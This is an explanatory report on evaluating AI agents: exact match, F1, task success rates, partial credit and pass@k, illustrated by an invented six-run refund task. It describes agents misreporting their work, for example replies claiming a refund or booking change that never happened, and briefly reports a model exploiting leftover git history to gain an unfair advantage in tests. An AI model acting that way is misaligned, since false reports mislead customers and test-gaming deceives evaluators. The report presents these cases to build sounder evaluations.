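# Measuring AI agents: task success, verified end states and constraint satisfaction

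## Answers, actions and end states: what there is to measure

An AI agent is a language model, together with its surrounding software, that acts through tools over several steps. Companies use agents to fix code, change bookings, pay refunds and route support requests. Anyone who builds or buys an agent wants to know how often it does the job properly, and the measured rate depends heavily on what the tester checks. A tester can grade a chatbot by the text it produces, but an agent also changes things such as database records, and its final message can confidently report a result that the database contradicts.

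### The parts of a run

Engineers call the software around the model a scaffold or harness. It passes the user's request to the model, carries out the calls that the model writes, and feeds the results back. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, similarly describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, treats any test of "an agent" this way. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) note that the same model can behave differently on their 555 customer-management tasks if it is given a different set of tools.

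A tool is a function that the model can call by writing its name and arguments. Read tools return information without changing anything, while write tools make changes. For example, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of 507 business tasks. Its retail tasks give the agent 17 read tools and 16 write tools for a small shop database of 22 tables and 86 rows, and a task takes 4.4 actions on average.

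The environment state is everything the agent's actions can change, such as database rows, files and settings. The end state is the environment state when the run stops. In CRM-Agent-Bench, a run stops when the simulated customer, played by a second language model, signals that the conversation is over, or after 30 turns or 1,200 seconds. The agent never sees the whole environment state, only the conversation and whatever its tools return, which may be incomplete or out of date. For this reason, both Banerjee and colleagues and Li and colleagues model a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting step by step on observations of a hidden state.

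The trajectory is the ordered record of a run's messages, tool calls and tool results. Some authors call it a "transcript" or "trace". The checker decides whether the run passed, and it can be a program, a test suite, a person or another model. It usually has access that the agent lacks. In ThinkingBox, the software on which ThinkingBox-Bench runs, the agent can call only the tools that the task permits. After the conversation ends, the test software fetches the records with a reserved tool that the agent can't see.

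Li and colleagues define a task as *x* = (*b*₀, *g*, *T*, *U*, *C*), where *b*₀ is the starting state of the records, *g* the user's goal, *T* the set of tools, *U* the policy that governs the simulated user's replies, and *C* a set of checks hidden from the agent. Each check takes the final state, the side effects and the trajectory as inputs and returns 1 or 0.

### Why scoring an agent differs from scoring an answer

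To test a question-answering system, a tester compares its output to a question with a reference answer. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this with testing agents, where the tester needs to know whether the system behaved correctly over time, under uncertainty and within its constraints.

Agents are hard to score partly because there is seldom only one right way to do a job. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) explain that an agent's actions keep changing the world it works in, so no single response settles whether it succeeded. They judge a run by its end state and count any trajectory that reaches the target state as correct. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of an agent changing a hotel booking. The agent might open the support ticket before the booking, skip a customer profile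 it doesn't need, or repeat a lookup after a temporary error. A checker that requires four specific calls in a fixed order would fail all of these runs, even though the guest gets the right booking each time. Keren and colleagues acknowledge that scoring only the end state leaves out efficiency and the quality of the conversation.

The user's side of the conversation also complicates measurement. In ThinkingBox-Bench, the opening request leaves out facts that the agent needs, and the simulated user provides them only when the agent asks. Later turns depend on earlier ones, so two runs of the same task can differ considerably, and a tester can't write the whole input in advance as they would for an exam question.

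Unlike an answer to a question, an action can change the starting point of the next run. A refund issued in one run is still in the database when the next begins, unless someone resets it. Anthropic reports that in some internal tests its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the log of past code changes) left over from earlier attempts. Unless every run starts in a clean environment, a tester cannot tell which run caused the end state.

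Wrong actions also have worse consequences than wrong answers, which a customer can sometimes ignore. If an agent applies a coupon to the wrong account, an example from Banerjee and colleagues, somebody has to find the change and undo it.

Scoring an agent by matching its answer against a reference comes from question answering, where researchers collected questions with known answers and counted how many a system got right. Scoring by checking a goal condition comes from automated planning, an older branch of AI. A planning problem consists of a starting state, a set of actions with stated effects, and a condition that must hold at the end. Any sequence of permitted actions that makes the condition true is a solution. Agent testing uses both methods because most tasks require the agent to give someone information and to change something.

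### What the agent said, what it did, what it left behind

It helps to separate three kinds of evidence about a run: the agent's messages to the user, especially the last one; its tool calls and their results; and the end state. The trajectory contains the messages and tool calls, but a tester has to inspect the environment to find the end state.

Microsoft gives an example in which the agent's answer and the end state disagree. A guest asks for a quiet room, away from the elevators and ice machines. The agent collects the booking reference, checks the reservation and tells the guest that it has added the request, but the special requests field on the booking is still empty. Someone reading only the reply might well pass this run. Anthropic makes the same distinction for flight bookings. An agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

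Checking the tool calls as well as the reply would catch the quiet-room failure, because the call that changes the booking is missing. But it would miss a failure that Banerjee and colleagues show, in which a $15.50 checkout goes through twice. The reply is acceptable, and all the required calls are there in the required order. The mistake shows only in the customer's loyalty balance, which is 310 points instead of 155.

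A tool call also doesn't prove that the action took effect. A payment system can reject a refund, and an agent can carry on regardless. Microsoft sorted the failed runs of twelve models by cause and found that in an average of 77.5%, the agent did not recover effectively from a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful lookup. So the result of a call matters as much as the call. CRM-Agent-Bench sensibly counts a required action only if the call succeeded, but counts a forbidden action against the agent even if the tool refused it.

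The end state doesn't show the path the agent took to reach it. Reading a record usually changes nothing in the end state, so skipping that step usually goes undetected. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk to study this. The written procedure tells the agent to confirm that an order is eligible before refunding it, but the refund tool pays out either way, much as a real payment interface would. If the agent skips the check on a full-price order that qualifies, the refund is still correct to the cent and the reply can be identical to that of a proper run. The omission shows only in the trajectory, where the eligibility check is missing.

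How often the kinds of evidence disagree depends on the tasks and the agents, but disagreement isn't rare. CRM-Agent-Bench has 402 tasks that include a check on the reply. Sixteen systems each attempted these tasks once, and Banerjee and colleagues counted 650 runs in which the reply passed its check but the run failed for another reason.

Some requirements can be checked only against what the agent said. In the quiet-room task, the agent must also tell the guest that the preference is subject to availability, and no database field records whether it did. Microsoft asks a language model the narrow question of whether the agent said this, and checks the booking and the ticket with ordinary code.

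### The refund task and its six runs

In an invented example, a customer writes to a shop's support agent about an order for a lamp and a desk. The customer wants to return the lamp, which cost $40, get the money back on the original card, and know the refund amount. The reference answer is "$40".

The agent must follow three rules:

- verify the customer's identity before doing anything else;
- get the customer's yes before refunding;
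- change nothing besides the lamp's return and refund.

These rules resemble the retail policy in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which requires the agent in a simulated shop to authenticate the customer first and get an explicit yes before changing an order. Anthropic sketches a similar refund test that requires, among other things, an identity check, a processed refund and a confirmation. The test also has a language model rate the agent's empathy, which is not covered here.

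At the start, the database shows a delivered lamp, a desk that has not yet shipped, and no refund. The agent has two read tools, one to verify identity and one to look up the order. It also has two write tools, one that marks an item as returned and refunds its price to a card, and one that cancels an item. A fifth tool transfers the conversation to a human colleague and changes no records. The customer is the account holder, and the lamp qualifies for a return. To keep the comparison simple, suppose that any reply stating an amount contains only that amount.

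Here are six runs of the task.

| Run | What the agent said | What it did | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "$40.00" | Verified identity, got the customer's yes, refunded the lamp | Lamp returned, $40 back on the original card, desk still on order |
| B | "$40" | Verified identity, made no refund call | No refund, both items as they were |
| C | "$40" | Got the customer's yes and refunded the lamp, without verifying identity | Lamp returned, $40 back on the original card, desk still on order |
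| D | "$40" | Verified identity, got the customer's yes, refunded the lamp, then cancelled the desk | Lamp returned, $40 back on the original card, desk cancelled |
| E | No amount, only that a colleague would take over | Handed over to a human | No refund, both items as they were |
| F | "$4.0" | Verified identity, got the customer's yes, refunded the lamp | Lamp returned, $40 back on the original card, desk still on order |

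Only run A is fully right. The agent does what the customer asked, follows the rules and states the correct amount, though with two decimal places that the reference answer lacks.

The other five runs fail in different ways, and some look the same if you check only the reply or only the database. B, C and D give the customer exactly the same reply, but the customer in B has no refund and the customer in D has lost a desk. A, C and F leave identical records, so a program that reads only the database can't distinguish A, the careful run, from C, which never asked who was writing, or F, which told the customer "$4.0". B and E also leave identical records, but the customer in B believes the money is on its way, while the customer in E knows that somebody still has to deal with the request.

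The failures are realistic. The failures that Li and colleagues say a test of tool calls alone can miss include an acceptable message over an unchanged backend, an update made before a required confirmation, and an extra side effect that breaks policy. Run B is an example of the first and run D of the last. Run C is similar to the second, but it skips a required identity check instead of a confirmation. Run E is more debatable as a failure. The agent was allowed to issue this refund, and the customer leaves the conversation without it, but handing over is right in many support cases, and a shop might well prefer it to B, C or D.

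How serious each fault is depends on who is judging it. An accountant would worry about D before F, and a security team would probably start with C. Each metric also gives some faults more weight than others, often implicitly. Exact match and F1 compare the reply, or a list of items or calls, with a reference. The task success rate is the share of runs that a checker passes, and repeated trials of the same task show how consistent that success is. Verified end-state checks read the records directly, and measures of constraint satisfaction test whether the agent kept to the rules. This report applies each of them to the same six runs, starting with exact match and F1, which need only a reference.

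## Exact match and F1

Exact match scores an answer 1 if it equals a reference string and 0 if it doesn't. F1 gives partial credit for overlap with the reference. Both usually follow the definitions in *SQuAD* (2016), the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Its questions are about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a short stretch of text from the paragraph.

### Comparing the words of an answer

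Two people who agree on an answer may still write it differently, so testers first normalise both strings, which means removing differences that shouldn't count. The official script for SQuAD is online as Hugging Face's *compute score*, on a site where researchers share models and datasets. It makes four changes in a fixed order:

1. put all letters in lower case;
2. delete all punctuation marks;
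3. remove the articles "a", "an" and "the";
4. reduce any run of spaces to one space.

Exact match is 1 if the two normalised strings are identical. If a question has several reference answers, the script compares the answer with each and keeps the best score.

F1 compares tokens, which here are the pieces of text between spaces. Their order doesn't matter, but repeats count. If the answer has *p* tokens, the reference has *r*, and they share *c*, then:

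- precision = *c* / *p*, the share of the answer's tokens that belong there;
- recall = *c* / *r*, the share of the reference's tokens that the answer contains;
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2*c* / (*p* + *r*).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, F1 is 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.55. So an answer can't score well by giving only a few safe words, or by including every word that might be right.

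In an example from *SQuAD*, one person answered "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match is 0, but F1 gives partial credit. After "the" is removed, the answers have two and four tokens and share two, so F1 is (2 × 2)/(2 + 4), or 0.67. When the researchers scored one person's answers against other people's, exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%. Most of the mismatches came from inessential phrases like this one, so exact match understated even careful readers' accuracy on this dataset.

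Token overlap works fairly well when every answer is a phrase copied from the same paragraph, but it is a poor measure of whether a sentence is true. Suppose the reference is "the flight was refunded" and the agent reports "The flight was not refunded". After the script drops the articles, the reference has three tokens, and all three appear in the agent's four-token answer. F1 is 6/7, or 0.86, which is about what SQuAD's human readers averaged, even though the answer means the opposite of the reference. The score is high because F1 gives "not" the same weight as any other token.

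Normalisation also fails to remove some harmless differences. *Quasar* (2017), a question-answering dataset that used the same two metrics, mentions human testers who lost marks for typing "0" where the reference had "zero".

### Scoring the six refund runs

The reference answer in the refund task is "$40", which the SQuAD script turns into "40" by deleting punctuation. Runs B, C and D replied "$40", so they pass. Run E gave no amount, so it fails. Run A replied "$40.00", which becomes "4000", so it fails. Run F told the customer "$4.0", which becomes "40", so it passes.

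Exact match is therefore 4 out of 6, or 67%. One of the two failures is A, the only run in which the agent did everything right. The four passes are a run with no refund, a run with no identity check, a run that cancelled the customer's desk and a run that quoted a tenth of the true amount. Token F1 doesn't help, because an amount is a single token, so it either matches completely or not at all.

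This result has two causes. The metric checks only the reply, so it can't detect what went wrong in B, C and D. The normaliser also deletes punctuation, which makes sense for phrases from Wikipedia but changes a number's value when it removes a decimal point. VisualQA's *Results Format Overview*, the scoring rules for a benchmark of questions about images, keeps decimal points, removes commas between digits and turns number words into digits. Under those rules F correctly fails, because "4.0" isn't "40". But A fails too, because the rules still compare text, and "40.00" isn't "40" either. The three runs that pass are all bad. Two teams can both report "exact match" while using different normalisation rules, so a score is hard to interpret without them.

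The example also makes the generous assumption that the reply is only an amount. If the agent had written "I have refunded $40 to your original card", exact match would be 0 and F1 would be 2/9, because only one of the reply's eight tokens is in the reference.

### GAIA's looser match

The GAIA benchmark handles both chatty replies and decimal points. It has 466 questions for general-purpose assistants, and most require browsing, reading files or combining several sources. One asks for the enrolment in a particular clinical trial as listed on a US government website, and the answer is 90. The prompt tells the agent to end with "FINAL ANSWER" followed by a number, a few words or a comma-separated list, with no units unless the question asks for them. The checker then applies a "quasi exact match", which normalises each type of answer differently (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, *GAIA*, 2023).

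The scoring code, which Hugging Face hosts, chooses the type by looking at the reference:

- If the reference is a number, the code strips dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the agent's answer and compares the two as numbers.
- If the reference contains a comma or semicolon, the code splits both answers into lists and compares them item by item, in order.
- Otherwise it removes spaces and punctuation, ignores capitals and compares the strings.

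With the reference stored as "40", this code does much better on the refund task. "$40.00" equals 40 and "$4.0" doesn't, so A passes and F fails. Four of the six runs still pass, but they are now A, B, C and D. If the reference is stored as "$40" instead, the dollar sign stops the code from reading it as a number. The code then compares strings and deletes the decimal points, so it fails A and passes F, just as the SQuAD script does.

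Lists have a similar problem. One of the paper's sample questions asks for an astronaut's surname and a number of minutes, separated by a semicolon, with commas as thousands separators. The printed reference answer is "White; 5876". The code splits lists at commas as well as semicolons, so an agent that followed the instruction and wrote "White; 5,876" would fail because its answer would be split into three items instead of two.

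Despite such quirks, tests of research and browsing agents still match short answers. These agents mostly deliver information, so the answer is their main output. Mialon and colleagues compare the design to proof of work, where a problem is laborious to solve but its solution is easy to verify. An agent can hardly guess the enrolment of an obscure trial, so a correct number is decent evidence that it found the right page. The check costs almost nothing to run, gives the same verdict every time, and avoids the biases of a language model judge. GAIA also leaves out tasks such as posting a comment or booking a meeting, so nothing needs to be reset between runs. *FALCA* (2026), a more recent study on training search agents, tests them partly on xbench-DeepSearch-2510, a set of 100 questions that each have a single verifiable answer.

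A benchmark can stop being informative even if its matching rule is good. In 2023, people answered 92% of GAIA's questions correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. The top entry on GAIA's test leaderboard, from June 2026, scored 93.36%, though the leaderboard shows only each system's best run. The maintainers have closed a second leaderboard, for the validation questions, because it was no longer informative.

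### F1 over lists of items

The answer to many research questions is a list, such as every country that meets three conditions. Exact match is harsh here, since an answer that misses one country out of fifty scores 0. Testers therefore often compute F1 over items instead of words. Precision is the share of submitted items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the agent found.

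DeepSearchQA (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of 900 such research prompts, reports this F1 beside a strict rate, the share of responses whose list is complete and contains nothing wrong. Gemini Deep Research Agent had an F1 of 81.90% but gave a fully correct list only 66.09% of the time. GPT-5 Pro had an F1 of 78.98% and a strict rate of 65.18%. Part of the gap comes from agents that stop before finding the obscure items, and part from agents that find everything and then add wrong items. If an agent lists all eight planets and Pluto, its precision is 8/9, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.94, but the list doesn't count towards the strict rate.

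Exact match and F1 can rank systems differently. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort got more lists fully correct than Gemini 3 Pro Preview (59.41% against 56.56%), but its F1 was lower (73.24% against 76.86%), and it more often returned lists with no correct items. Someone who will check and extend the list by hand might prefer the higher F1, but a list that goes straight into another program needs to be fully correct. Scores have since risen. In August 2026, OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, measured 77.0% accuracy on this benchmark for its best configuration, which used Claude Opus 5.

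The gap widens when each item has details attached. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) asked agents to build 228 tables from Korean web pages, such as one listing every low-cost airline flying in Korea with its parent company, launch year, hub and fleet size. GPT-5.5 usually found the right items, with an F1 of 92.8% on row names, but it often got their details wrong. Its F1 fell to 53.7% when a row counted only if every cell was right, and it got only 19.3% of the tables entirely right.

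Some of these errors could have been correct values that the agent wrote in an unexpected form. Jeong tried to rule this out with a checker that accounts for each column's type. It accepts "12,742 km" where the reference has "12742", and a year where the reference has a full date. Jeong then had a language model re-check the cells marked wrong in columns of names, places and free text. The row score rose by only 0.8 to 4.9 points for the nine systems re-scored this way, so most of the remaining errors were real.

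Jeong calls the share of perfect tables the outcome that matters but, with good reason, ranks systems by the row score. Most systems complete so few whole tables that the share of perfect tables barely separates them, and a system can raise its share by getting a few short tables perfect. Solar-Open-2-preview completed more tables than GPT-5.4-mini (9.7% against 5.7%) but got fewer rows right (24.4% against 33.3%).

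All of this assumes that mistakes are about equally serious, which is reasonable for a reading list but much less so for actions. Suppose an agent has to send ten private emails to ten people, and it sends nine correctly and one to a stranger. Nine of the ten addresses it used are right, and it reached nine of the ten intended people, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9. If it had sent the nine and skipped the tenth, F1 would be about 0.95, only 0.05 higher, even though no private email would have leaked. No choice of averaging fixes this, because F1 counts items and doesn't account for how much harm each mistake does.

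### F1 over tool calls

F1 can also measure what the agent did, by comparing its tool calls with a list of required calls. *ARCHER* (2026), a study of small models that use a calculator, defines tool precision as the share of the agent's calls that match a required call, and tool recall as the share of required calls that the agent made. A call matches only if it has the right quantities, operation and position in the sequence.

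The refund task requires two calls, one to verify the customer's identity and one to refund the lamp. For simplicity, a call counts as a match if its tool and arguments are right, regardless of its position.

| Run | Calls made | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | verify, refund | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | verify | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| C | refund | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| D | verify, refund, cancel desk | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 |
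| E | transfer to a human | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | verify, refund | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This improves on matching replies, since A now gets full marks and B no longer does. But F ties with A, because the wrong amount appears only in the reply. D scores higher than B and C, although cancelling somebody's desk is arguably the worst outcome of the three. E comes last, although it handed the customer to a colleague and did no damage. The customer's yes doesn't appear in the table because it is a message, not a call.

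The score depends heavily on the reference list. An agent that looked up an order before refunding it would lose precision unless the list included the lookup. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) compares each step of 102 tasks with a single intended chain of tools, and acknowledges that this strict count may penalise valid alternatives. Correct behaviour can also score badly on tasks that require no calls. ARCHER's formulas divide by at least 1 to avoid dividing by zero, so an agent that correctly makes no calls on such a task gets 0 for both precision and recall. This hardly matters for arithmetic problems, which always need the calculator, but it would matter for a support agent that should sometimes refuse.

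Other studies use the name "F1" for related quantities. *ToolSearcher* (2026) computes it over the tools that a system selects from a large catalogue, before any of them are called. It also reports how often the selection is exactly right and whether an agent given those tools can complete tasks. *ToolOPD* (2026) reports a "Solve-F1" that combines the precision of tool use with the rate of task completion. This isn't F1 in the usual sense, because the two figures don't measure the same set of items. An agent with a tool precision of 0.9 that completes half its tasks would score 0.64, as would an agent with a precision of 0.5 that completes 90% of its tasks.

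### Averaging over many tasks

There are two common ways to compute a single F1 score for many tasks. Macro averaging computes F1 for each task and takes the mean. Micro averaging adds up the matches, the agent's items and the reference items across all tasks, then computes F1 from the totals.

For tool calls in the six refund runs, the macro-averaged F1 is 0.69. Across all six runs, the agent made 10 calls, 8 of which matched the 12 required calls, so the micro-averaged F1 is 2 × 8 / (10 + 12), or 0.73. The macro average is lower mostly because run E, which scored zero, has one-sixth of the weight in it but accounts for only a few of the pooled calls.

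The gap can be much larger. If one research task has 100 correct items and nine others have one each, an agent that gets the long list entirely right and gives one wrong answer on each of the others has a micro F1 of 0.92 and a macro F1 of 0.10. Micro averaging suits questions about items, such as how many of all the invoices the agent found. Macro averaging suits questions about tasks or customers. SQuAD and DeepSearchQA use macro averages, while *M^3-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, pools its tool calls. Rates of rule-following involve the same choice.

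*AutoOntologyBench* (Shao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can organise technical knowledge into an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a field and how they relate, and then use it. Part of the work is matching entries in one database to entries in another, such as enzyme codes to chemical reactions. The benchmark scores these pairs with F1 against expert-curated mappings. It pools the pairs within each of seven families of tasks and then takes the mean of the seven results, so that each family counts equally even if one has thousands of pairs. Every model scored at least 0.63 on one family and no model exceeded 0.12 on another, so the average describes neither well.

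### Outputs that nobody can score

Shao and colleagues report both mapping F1 and task success, the share of all runs that the source's own software accepts. Task success includes every run launched, and those that crash or exhaust their budget count as failures. Mapping F1 excludes any output that the scoring program can't parse, so an agent could raise its F1 by failing to produce a readable mapping on the hard tasks, without getting more mappings right.

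For this reason the benchmark always reports F1 alongside coverage, the share of the 362 mapping tasks on which the model produced a readable mapping. GLM 5.3 had a higher F1 than Qwen 3.8-max, 0.286 against 0.243, but its coverage was only 28.7%, compared with 98.9% for Qwen. If the published F1 is an average over readable outputs, counting the unreadable ones as zeros would give GLM about 0.08 and Qwen about 0.24. Qwen also had the higher task success rate over the whole benchmark, 32.1% against 29.6%.

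Coverage also mattered for later work. When agents could build an ontology from the documents they had retrieved, task success rose by 6.1 points on average over retrieval alone. GLM 5.3 gained only 3.2 points, while Qwen 3.7 Flash, which had the lowest mapping F1 of the nine models (0.208) but 95.0% coverage, gained 7.4. Based on mapping F1 alone, one would have expected GLM 5.3 to gain more.

Jeong's Korean benchmark uses the other convention and gives little or no credit to a response without a readable table. This closes the loophole, but the score then mixes the ability to find information with the ability to present it in a table. Solar-Open-2-preview scored only 44.0% on row names, largely because it often searched at length and then wrote its findings as prose. It produced a readable table in only 62.7% of cases. Either convention is defensible as long as the share of readable outputs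 is reported next to the score.

### When exact match is the right tool

Exact match works well when a question has only one right answer, that answer can be written in only one way, and the agent can get it only by doing the work. The clinical-trial question easily meets the first two conditions. It meets the third as long as nobody has posted the answer key where a browsing agent might find it. Jeong gives out the Korean test data only on request for this reason.

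The refund task fails the third condition. An agent can read the lamp's price in the order record and reply "$40" without refunding anything, as happened in run B. Better normalisation can't help, because the string is correct but doesn't prove that the refund happened.

A tester can, however, design a string that shows whether the agent carried out a step. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) gave agents simulated procurement projects of up to 18 steps, with users who asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and mentioned finished ones again. The project plan contains a completion code for each step, and each request carries a new work-order number. To carry out a step, the agent writes a receipt line with both, such as "ref RC-4808/#W1941". The checker looks for exactly that string, so an agent gets no credit for just saying that the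 step is done. The code identifies the step, and the work-order number shows that the agent carried it out in response to this request and isn't repeating an old receipt.

Under exact match, a run passes only if the agent carried out every step it should have, exactly once, and no step it shouldn't have. No language model had to judge whether the agent's account of its work was convincing. Qwen3-235B without extended reasoning passed 38% of the ten-step projects when it had only the conversation. When software outside the model tracked the steps, showed the agent which were due and rejected receipts that broke the rules, the model passed 98%.

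Zhang and colleagues address a weakness in the design. An agent may decline to repeat a finished step and quote the code and number while explaining why. The main scoring rule finds that string and counts the step as done again, while a second rule treats a receipt inside an explicit refusal as a citation. Under the main rule, refusing bad receipts often worked better than simply telling Qwen3-235B what was due, but under the second rule the difference was not statistically significant in any of the tests. For a smaller model, most of the apparent repeats came after the agent had already said that the step was done. Because a receipt line is only text, the researchers also tested real actions, using a version in which each step is a tool that stamps the work-order number into a file. The smaller model didn't make this kind of error in that version.

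The shop could borrow the idea by having its refund tool return a new confirmation number each time a refund goes through, and requiring the agent to quote it. Exact match on that number would fail B and E, which made no refund, and pass A, C, D and F. This is the third score of 4 out of 6, each from a different set of runs. A match proves that the refund went through, but it doesn't cover the identity check that C skipped, the desk that D cancelled or the amount that F told the customer.

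## Task success and repeated trials

Most tests of agents reduce each run to a yes or a no. The task success rate is the mean of these verdicts, with a pass counting as 1 and a fail as 0. For *M* tasks with *n* runs each:

success rate = (sum of the *M* × *n* verdicts) / (*M* × *n*)

Unlike exact match, success rate works for any task that a checker can judge, from a refund to a software fix. But the formula doesn't specify how to judge success, which is the hard part, so two success rates, like two exact-match scores, may measure different things.

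### The checker sets the rate

Here are four checkers for the refund task, each stricter than the one above it.

| What the checker requires | Runs that pass | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| $40 back on the original card | A, C, D, F | 67% |
| The same, and no unrelated change to the records | A, C, F | 50% |
| The same, and the right amount in the reply | A, C | 33% |
| The same, and an identity check before anything else | A | 17% |

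Every row covers the same agent and the same six runs. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) makes the general point that a score is evidence only about the properties someone checked.

The effect can be just as large in published tests. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks. One is to find a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at, and to name the files that settle the budget and the timing. Of 846 runs of this task, 828 chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed all nine checks, a success rate of 26%. Another 518 failed only because they didn't name the right files. Without that requirement, the rate would have been 87%. The strict verdict is defensible because the task included naming the files, but most of the failed runs would probably satisfy someone who only wanted a restaurant.

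Benchmarks also set different pass marks. In *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated workplaces, a run counts as a success if it scores at least 0.8 out of 1. *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work from the command line, requires every necessary check to pass. Scores also depend on the computing resources available. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the gap between the set-ups with the most and least resources was 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark.

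### Partial credit

Binary scoring gives the same failing score to an agent that did nothing and one that missed only the last of thirty steps. This makes it harder for developers to see what to fix, and for anyone to compare weak agents on hard tasks, since those agents may all score close to zero.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, introduced a progress rate for this purpose. They split each goal into subgoals. To put a clean egg in the microwave, an agent has to open the fridge, take out an egg, clean it in the sink and put it in the microwave, so opening the fridge raises the progress rate from 0 to 0.25. With *K* subgoals, the rate after step *t* is the largest share of them that any state up to then has matched:

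progress rate = max over states *s*₀ … *s*ₜ of (subgoals matched in that state / *K*)

For tasks where a program can directly measure how close the state is to the goal, a similarity score between 0 and 1 replaces the share of subgoals. The rate is the maximum score reached so far, so it never falls. An agent that gets three-quarters of the way and then undoes its work still scores 0.75. This is useful for finding out how far the agent got but misleading about the state it left behind.

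Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, used checkpoints instead, in 175 tasks set in a simulated software company. Each checkpoint is worth a number of points, and finishing the whole task earns a large bonus:

partial score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if every checkpoint passed, otherwise 0)

An unfinished task always scores below 0.5. The best agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had a mean partial score of 39.3%. That works out to about 48% of the available points on an average task, and about 26% on the tasks it didn't finish. So a typical failure came early, which the completion rate alone doesn't show.

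In longer tasks the two measures can differ widely. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 computer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and have an average of 27 checkpoints. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks but had a partial score of 54.8%. On the longest tasks, completion fell almost to zero while partial scores stayed high. The researchers found that agents handled individual actions well but dropped constraints, missed information that arrived midway and skipped verification.

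How good a score of 54.8% is depends on how useful a half-finished task is. Half of a literature search is still useful. But one of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks is to submit an expense claim, and an agent could do most of the work by gathering all the receipts and filling in every field, but never submit the claim. The employee would then not be reimbursed.

The refund task has the same problem. Suppose there are five equally weighted checkpoints: the identity check, the customer's yes, the refund, the correct amount in the reply, and no unrelated changes. Run A scores 1, C, D and F score 0.8, B scores 0.6 and E scores 0.2. The mean is 0.70, although only one of the six runs meets all five checkpoints. B earns its 0.6 without issuing a refund, partly for telling the customer about a refund that doesn't exist. E earns its 0.2 for making no unrelated changes, so an agent that did nothing would score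 the same.

Prerequisites remove some of this undeserved credit. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, a checkpoint counts as failed if any checkpoint it depends on failed. If the correct amount depends on the refund, B's score drops to 0.4. *Bank-World* (2026), a set of banking tasks, goes further and sets the whole score to zero if the agent fails a mandatory requirement. Even so, its two measures can rank different models first. When Claude Opus graded the multi-turn tasks, Gemini had the higher mean score (0.571 against 0.566 for Opus) and Opus had the higher rate of full passes, but neither difference was conclusive.

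*AutomationBench* (2026) takes the simplest approach, giving no partial credit and recording how close each run came only as a diagnostic. That seems right for work that has no value until it is finished, because the success rate is closer than a partial score to what a customer gets. The partial score still helps a developer find the step that failed.

### At least once, or every time

An agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, because the model picks its words partly at random, and so does a simulated user. Two measures of success over repeated runs are pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs of a task passes, and pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all *k* pass. Pass@k comes from code generation, where unit tests can pick out a working program from many attempts. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* because a customer-service agent has to get the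 same kind of request right repeatedly.

Suppose a tester runs a task *n* times and *c* of the runs pass. Now draw *k* of those runs at random. Writing C(*n*,*k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, there are C(*n*,*k*) possible draws. In C(*c*,*k*) of them every run is a pass, and in C(*n*−*c*,*k*) every run is a failure. So for this task:

- pass^k = C(*c*,*k*) / C(*n*,*k*)
- pass@k = 1 − C(*n*−*c*,*k*) / C(*n*,*k*)

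The tester then averages pass^*k* and pass@*k* over all tasks. For a task with five runs, three passes and *k* = 2, there are ten possible pairs of runs. Both runs pass in three pairs, so pass^2 is 0.3, and at least one run passes in nine, so pass@2 is 0.9.

Drawing distinct runs gives an unbiased estimate of pass^*k*, because any *k* distinct runs are a fair sample of *k* attempts. Estimating pass^2 as (3/5)², or 0.36, allows the same run to be drawn twice, so on average this method overstates the true value. When *k* is 1, both formulas reduce to *c*/*n*, the ordinary success rate.

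Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly on these measures. For example, two agents might both succeed 60% of the time on a set of ten tasks, but the first always solves the same six tasks and never solves the remaining four, while the second has a 0.6 chance of solving each task.

| Agent | Success rate | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same six tasks | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
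| Solves each task with probability 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.97 |

For the second agent, pass^4 is 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, and pass@4 is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 0.97. At any given success rate, an agent like the first has the highest possible pass^k and the lowest possible pass@k, while an agent like the second has the lowest possible pass^k and the highest possible pass@k.

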